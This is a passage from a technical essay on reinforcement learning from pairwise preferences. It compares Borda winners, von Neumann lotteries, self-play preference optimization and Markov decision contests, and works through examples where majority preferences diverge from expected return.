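Adding a copy of an action breaks the tie. If a fourth action does exactly what B does, A has two rivals that it usually beats, and its score rises to 0.519. C's score falls to 0.481, and A becomes the Borda winner. Copying C instead would make B the winner, and copying A would make C the winner. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, count this sensitivity to copies as a weakness of the Borda winner. The weakness matters in a decision process, where several actions in a state often have the same effect.

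### The von Neumann winner

A lottery w chooses each option i with probability w(i). It is a von Neumann winner if, for every option j,

sum of w(i) × p(i, j) over all i ≥ 1/2

where p(j, j) counts as 1/2. No other lottery beats it either, because a lottery's chance of winning is an average of its options' chances.

Such a lottery always exists because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Suppose two players secretly name options i and j, and the first player wins with probability p(i, j). The theorem implies that the highest chance of winning the first player can guarantee with a lottery equals the lowest chance the second player can limit them to. The game treats both players alike, so this chance is 1/2, and any lottery that guarantees it is a von Neumann winner.

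For the three-action cycle, the von Neumann winner is a lottery that gives each action a probability of one third. Its expected return is 5.33, less than A's. If A's best return were 1,200 instead of 12, no vote would change, so the lottery would stay the same. Its expected return would then be about 137, while A's would be 402.

In any cycle of three, each option's share of the lottery is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. Xu and colleagues' two-step process shows how far apart the two concepts can be:

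| First action | Expected return | Borda score | Share of the von Neumann lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 0.208 | 0.36 | 24% |
| a1 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 5% |
| a2 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 71% |

The Borda winner is by far the worst action. It wins because its large majority over a0 raises its average. The lottery puts most of its probability on the best action and has an expected return of 0.265.

Adding copies of an option also leaves the rest of the lottery unchanged, since the copies divide the original option's share between them. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that the von Neumann winner is the only concept that combines a property of this kind with another desirable one, which is that merging two populations with the same winner doesn't change the winner.

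A small change in the votes can still change the lottery greatly. In Xu and colleagues' process, a0 beats a2 52% of the time. If that share fell to just above 50%, the lottery would choose a2 about 75% of the time. If it fell just below 50%, a2 would beat both rivals and the lottery would always choose it. Bhatia and colleagues note that the lottery's guaranteed chance of winning is much more stable than the lottery itself, so a learner with slightly wrong vote shares may find the wrong lottery, but it will be one that loses only narrowly.

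They also question whether people judge a lottery by averaging how its options do. In their example, 60% of people prefer a comfortable self-driving policy to a fast one, yet a majority prefers an even mixture of the two to either, perhaps because the mixture is both comfortable enough and fast enough. By the definition above, the mixture should lose to the comfortable policy. The objection matters if people evaluate a policy as a whole, but if they see only one trajectory drawn from each lottery, averaging is correct by construction.

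### Why lotteries don't fix the rare-reward failure

If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner. Call the Condorcet winner c. Always choosing c is a von Neumann winner because c ties with itself and beats every other option. Now take any von Neumann winner w and let it play against c. Its chance of winning is

w(c) × 1/2 + sum of w(i) × p(i, c) over all i other than c

Each p(i, c) in the sum is below 1/2. If w gave any option other than c a positive probability, the total would be below 1/2, and c would beat w. So w must always choose c.

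In the two-step example, a1 returns 10 one time in ten and 0.9 otherwise, while a2 always returns 1. Option a2 wins the noiseless vote on single trajectories, so the von Neumann winner is to choose a2 every time. With only two options, an option's Borda score is its share of the vote against the other, so the Borda winner is always the majority winner, which here is a2.

Allowing lotteries therefore removes the problem of cycles but not the problem of rare rewards. As before, no cleverer way of counting the same votes would help, but a change in the comparisons can. With a linear judge, for instance, the Borda score is

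B(i) = 1/2 + [ Q(i) − average Q of the other options ] / (2D)

where Q is an option's expected return. The Borda winner is then the optimal action, and so is the von Neumann winner, because the optimal action beats every rival.

### Searching for the lottery by self-play

A decision process usually has too many policies for a learner to write down a preference matrix and solve the game. Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, instead trains a policy towards the solution. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Two players who both use a von Neumann winner are in such an equilibrium.

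Wang and colleagues find it by training two policies against each other. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one is enough. If both players start with the same policy and update it by the same rule, they see mirror images of the same results and stay identical, so the learner can drop one of them. In practice, their Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) repeats these steps:

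1. The learner runs its current policy to produce a trajectory.
2. The judge compares this trajectory with about ten recent ones from the same learner. The trajectory's reward depends on how many of these comparisons it wins.
3. The learner divides the reward equally among the trajectory's steps and passes it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. The new trajectory replaces the oldest of the ten.

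The reward is much like a Borda score, except that the opponent comes from the learner's own recent behavior and not from a uniform draw. In a cycle, the policy therefore never has to settle. When it mostly chooses A, C wins most often and gains probability. B then does well against C, and A against B. The guarantee applies to the average of the policies over all rounds. With H steps, A actions and T rounds, the theoretical version of SPO comes within

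2H × √(2 ln A / T)

of a von Neumann winner, on a scale where a certain win counts as 1 and a certain loss as −1. For five steps and three actions, reducing this to 0.1 takes about 22,000 rounds.

In the two-step example, SPO converges to a2. If the policy starts by choosing each action half the time, a1 wins 30% of comparisons against it and a2 wins 70%, counting ties as half. As the learner shifts towards a2, a1's share of wins falls towards 10%. Swamy and colleagues prove that SPO converges faster when one policy clearly beats all the others, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. This helps when the majority is right, but here the learner reaches the wrong action sooner.

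They also write that if a reward function explains the preferences, the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy for that reward. Wang and colleagues state the same result but require deterministic transitions, a condition that the two-step example shows to be necessary.

Experiments by Swamy and colleagues fit this. They trained simulated robots, whose movements involve little randomness, using a judge that always preferred the higher return. SPO learned as fast as a method that kept retraining a reward model, and sometimes faster. When the judge instead gave the wrong answer with some fixed probability, SPO could on average withstand an error rate about ten percentage points higher than the other method before its performance fell to the same level.

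SPO's main advantage is with preferences that no reward function can represent. Swamy and colleagues pooled three simulated populations whose preferences formed a cycle, and SPO found the von Neumann lottery almost exactly. In another test, the judge preferred runs with a high total reward but a limited reward in the last quarter. SPO learned to collect more reward early on, while the reward-model method did not. However, that reward model could score only one step at a time, so it could not represent the limit.

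### Borda scores over many steps

*Reinforcement Learning from Adversarial Preferences in Tabular MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) extends the Borda winner from dueling bandits to processes with many states. In each state, the learner chooses a pair from K arms and sees which one the judge prefers. The pair also determines the probabilities of the next state. The judge's preferences can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The loss at each step is 1 minus the average Borda score of the two arms. The learner's regret is its total loss over T episodes minus that of the best fixed policy.

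They first proved that any learner's regret must in the worst case grow at least in proportion to (H²SK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), for S states and H steps. Their best algorithm for large numbers of states or arms had a gap to this bound. In a revision from October 2026, for which they used AI models including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 to improve the bounds, they closed the gap. When the learner knows the transition probabilities, the best achievable regret is now, apart from a logarithmic factor and for large enough T,

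(H³SK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

With numerical losses, regret can grow as slowly as √T. A learner then needs four times as many episodes to halve its average regret per episode, compared with eight times as many with Borda scores. For 20 states, 5 steps and 3 arms, the formula gives an average regret of 0.1 after 7.5 million episodes, ignoring constant factors.

Learning is slow because estimating a Borda score means comparing an arm with all the others, including bad ones. In an ordinary dueling bandit, the harm from a bad comparison is limited to one round, but in a decision process the comparison can also lead to a state where every later choice is bad. In Tsuchiya and colleagues' worst case, every informative comparison leads to a penalty that lasts for much of the episode. If the learner's choices don't affect the transitions, the factor H³ in the formula falls to H².

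Not knowing the transition probabilities adds regret that grows only with √T, so over a long enough run it is smaller than the regret from learning the preferences.

Maximizing total Borda score doesn't always maximize total reward, even if every judgment is correct. A Borda score compares an arm only with the other arms in the same state, so the scores in every state average one half. Suppose an agent can go to a state where both arms give a reward of 10 or to one where the arms give rewards of 1 and 0. In the first state, both arms tie and score 1/2. In the second, the better arm scores more than 1/2, so an agent that maximizes its total score goes there and gets a reward of 1 instead of 10. A linear judge wouldn't change this, because the scores would still be relative to the state's average. To get a high return, a learner can use Borda scores to choose between actions in one state, but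 shouldn't add them up to choose between states.

### Markov decision contests

Because SPO's judge scores whole trajectories, the policy in its theoretical guarantee may need to depend on everything that has happened in the run so far. A learner can't store such a policy for a task with thousands of steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing single steps. They replace the reward function of a Markov decision process with a preference margin M and call the result a Markov decision contest.

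The margin M(z, z′) is the amount of utility someone would give up to see step z instead of step z′, where a step consists of a state and an action. Swapping the steps reverses the sign, so M(z, z′) = −M(z′, z). The margin can be a preference probability minus one half, but it can also be larger.

The process runs forever. Let x(z) be the share of steps that policy π spends on z in the long run, and x′(z′) the share that policy π′ spends on z′. The average margin of π over π′ is

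sum of x(z) × x′(z′) × M(z, z′) over all z and z′

A policy is optimal if its average margin over every other policy is at least zero. This is the von Neumann winner, except that the comparisons are between steps from the two policies' long-run behavior and larger margins count for more.

#### Why the policy needs no memory

The average margin depends only on the long-run shares. Colaço Carr and colleagues assume that, under any fixed policy, the process ends up moving within a single set of states, wherever it started. A policy without memory can then reproduce the long-run shares of any policy with memory, provided that those shares exist. In each state s, it chooses action a with probability

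x(s, a) / [ sum of x(s, b) over all actions b ]

For example, a policy that alternates between two actions each time it visits a state spends half its visits on each. Tossing a coin on every visit gives the same shares, so the average margin against any opponent is also the same. The agent can therefore ignore its history without losing anything. Unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, it may still have to choose at random, because preferences between steps can form a cycle.

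#### Solving a contest exactly

The standard way to solve a game treats every deterministic policy as a separate option. In the earlier example with three actions in each of ten states, that means 59,049 options. Colaço Carr and colleagues work with the long-run shares instead and get a much smaller linear program, a problem of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. It looks for shares x, one number h(s) for each state, and the largest κ such that, for every state s′ and action a′,

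[ sum of x(z) × M(z, (s′, a′)) over all z ] + [ expected h of the state after (s′, a′) ] − h(s′) ≥ κ

The shares must also add up to 1, and the agent must enter and leave each state equally often. κ is the average margin that the policy guarantees against any opponent, and the numbers h account for where the opponent's actions lead. The best κ is always 0 because an opponent can copy the policy.

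For S states and A actions, the program has SA + S + 1 variables and 2SA + S + 1 constraints. The example has 41 variables and 71 constraints, compared with 30 and 41 for the usual linear program with rewards, so allowing cyclic preferences adds little computation.

#### Hedged Policy Iteration

For processes with too many states to list, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI). It starts with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability, and then repeats three steps:

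1. Work out the long-run shares of the current policy.
2. Score each step by its average margin over the current policy's steps. From these scores, calculate the total Q(s, a) that the agent can expect if it takes a in s and then follows the current policy.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(s, a)), where η is a learning rate, and rescale the probabilities in each state so that they add up to 1.

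After N rounds, HPI returns the policy whose long-run shares are the average of those from all rounds. If the process also doesn't visit its states in a fixed rhythm, the largest average margin that any opponent can have over this policy is at most

4 × M_max × τ × √(ln A / N)

where M_max is the largest possible margin and τ is larger when policies take longer to settle into their long-run behavior. Four times as many rounds halve the bound.

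To test the method with neural networks, Colaço Carr and colleagues compared two versions of HPI with SPO, which they call SPPO, on 13 tasks with simulated robots. Most runs lasted up to 2,048 steps. In the eleven tasks with an ordinary reward, the margin was the difference in reward. The other two tasks had cyclic preferences. In one, which used a walking robot, height beat speed, speed beat stability and stability beat height, so the best policy spent a third of its time on each. The table counts the tasks on which one method learned clearly faster over ten repetitions.

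| | HPI faster than SPPO | SPPO faster than HPI | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPI, 11 reward tasks | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| HPI-Clip, 11 reward tasks | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| HPI, 2 cyclic tasks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| HPI-Clip, 2 cyclic tasks | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When the methods had to learn the margins from 100,000 simulated comparisons, the results were similar.

The advantage comes largely from more detailed feedback. SPPO spreads one score over a whole run, whereas HPI scores each step. When Colaço Carr and colleagues averaged the scores over more steps, performance fell in most tasks. The experiments are good evidence that step-by-step margins help in long tasks if a learner can get them, but weaker evidence about learning from people, because in the main tests on the eleven reward tasks the learner in effect received the rewards themselves.

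#### What the margin has to measure

A contest can choose the right action in the two-step example, but only with the right margins. Suppose the process restarts after each run, so the agent spends half its steps in the starting state, where the reward is zero. If the margin is the difference in reward, a1's average margin over a2 is 0.405, so the contest correctly chooses a1. This margin favors the optimal choice in general, because its average is the difference between the policies' average rewards.

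If the margin is instead 1 for the larger reward and −1 for the smaller, a1's average margin is −0.2 and a2 is optimal, so the contest has the same flaw as a noiseless vote.

Margins can be differences in reward exactly when, for any three steps, the margin of the first over the third equals the margin of the first over the second plus that of the second over the third. For payments of 10, 1 and 0.9, the margins 9, 0.1 and 9.1 meet this condition because 9 + 0.1 = 9.1. Margins that record only which payment is larger do not, because all three are 1 and 1 + 1 is not 1.

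Vote shares from a logistic judge can fail too. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that using Bradley–Terry probabilities as margins doesn't generally lead to the policy with the highest reward. In the two-step example, using them with a sharpness of γ = 10 again leads to a2. Colaço Carr and colleagues recommend fitting M so that σ(M) matches the vote shares, where σ is the logistic link, which ideally recovers the differences in reward. This is the same idea as recovering returns from a judge's error rates, and it has the same limits.

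### Majority or expectation as the goal

So far, choosing a2 in the two-step example has counted as a failure because the goal was the highest expected return. Weng gives two reasons to aim for the majority winner instead. First, if an agent will face a decision only a few times, the expected return may be unsuitable because it ignores variability and attitudes to risk. Second, in a competition, what matters is the chance of doing better than someone else.

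The first reason has some force. Someone who runs the two-step process once has a 90% chance of doing better with a2, and may never see the jackpot that makes a1 better on average. But this reason weakens quickly with repetition. The chance that a1 gives the larger total over several runs is the same as its chance of winning a comparison of batches. Someone who wants the action more likely to give the larger total should therefore switch to a1 at seven runs, or later if the jackpot is rarer.

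Someone who takes expected return as the goal can reply that few decisions stand alone. If a person faces 100 different choices like the two-step example, each only once, and the outcomes are independent, choosing the riskier action every time has about a 99.97% chance of leaving them with more. This reply is weaker when one decision is so large that no others can offset its outcome.

They can also reply that the majority criterion is a poor way to allow for risk. In the earlier example, the majority prefers a gamble that pays 1.1 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise to a sure payment of 1. Nobody who dislikes risk would agree, since the gamble is more variable and worse on average. The usual way to represent caution is to give each return a utility that rises more slowly as returns grow, and then maximize expected utility. This accounts for how bad the bad outcomes are. It can also favor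 a2 in the two-step example, but only for someone quite cautious. A person whose utility is the logarithm of the return, so that doubling a return is always worth the same, would still choose a1.

This second reply is persuasive against majority voting, but it also weakens the case for maximizing expected return. The consistency condition from the previous section supports maximizing the expected value of some measure of how much outcomes matter to the decision-maker, but the returns in a particular process may not be that measure. If they are only points or money, a cautious person can reasonably reject the action with the highest expected return. That person would still need to know how much better one outcome is than another, which a noiseless vote on single trajectories can't show.

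Weng's second reason is stronger. If two people each run the two-step process once and the higher return wins a prize, a player who chooses a1 against a2 loses nine times in ten. A defender of expected return can accept this and set the reward to 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The expected return then equals the chance of winning, so maximizing one also maximizes the other against any known opponent.

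The von Neumann winner is also useful when the opponent's choice is unknown. In the three-action cycle, a player who always chooses A has the highest expected return but loses five times in nine to an opponent who always chooses C. The von Neumann winner, which picks each action a third of the time, wins half the time on average, whatever the opponent does.
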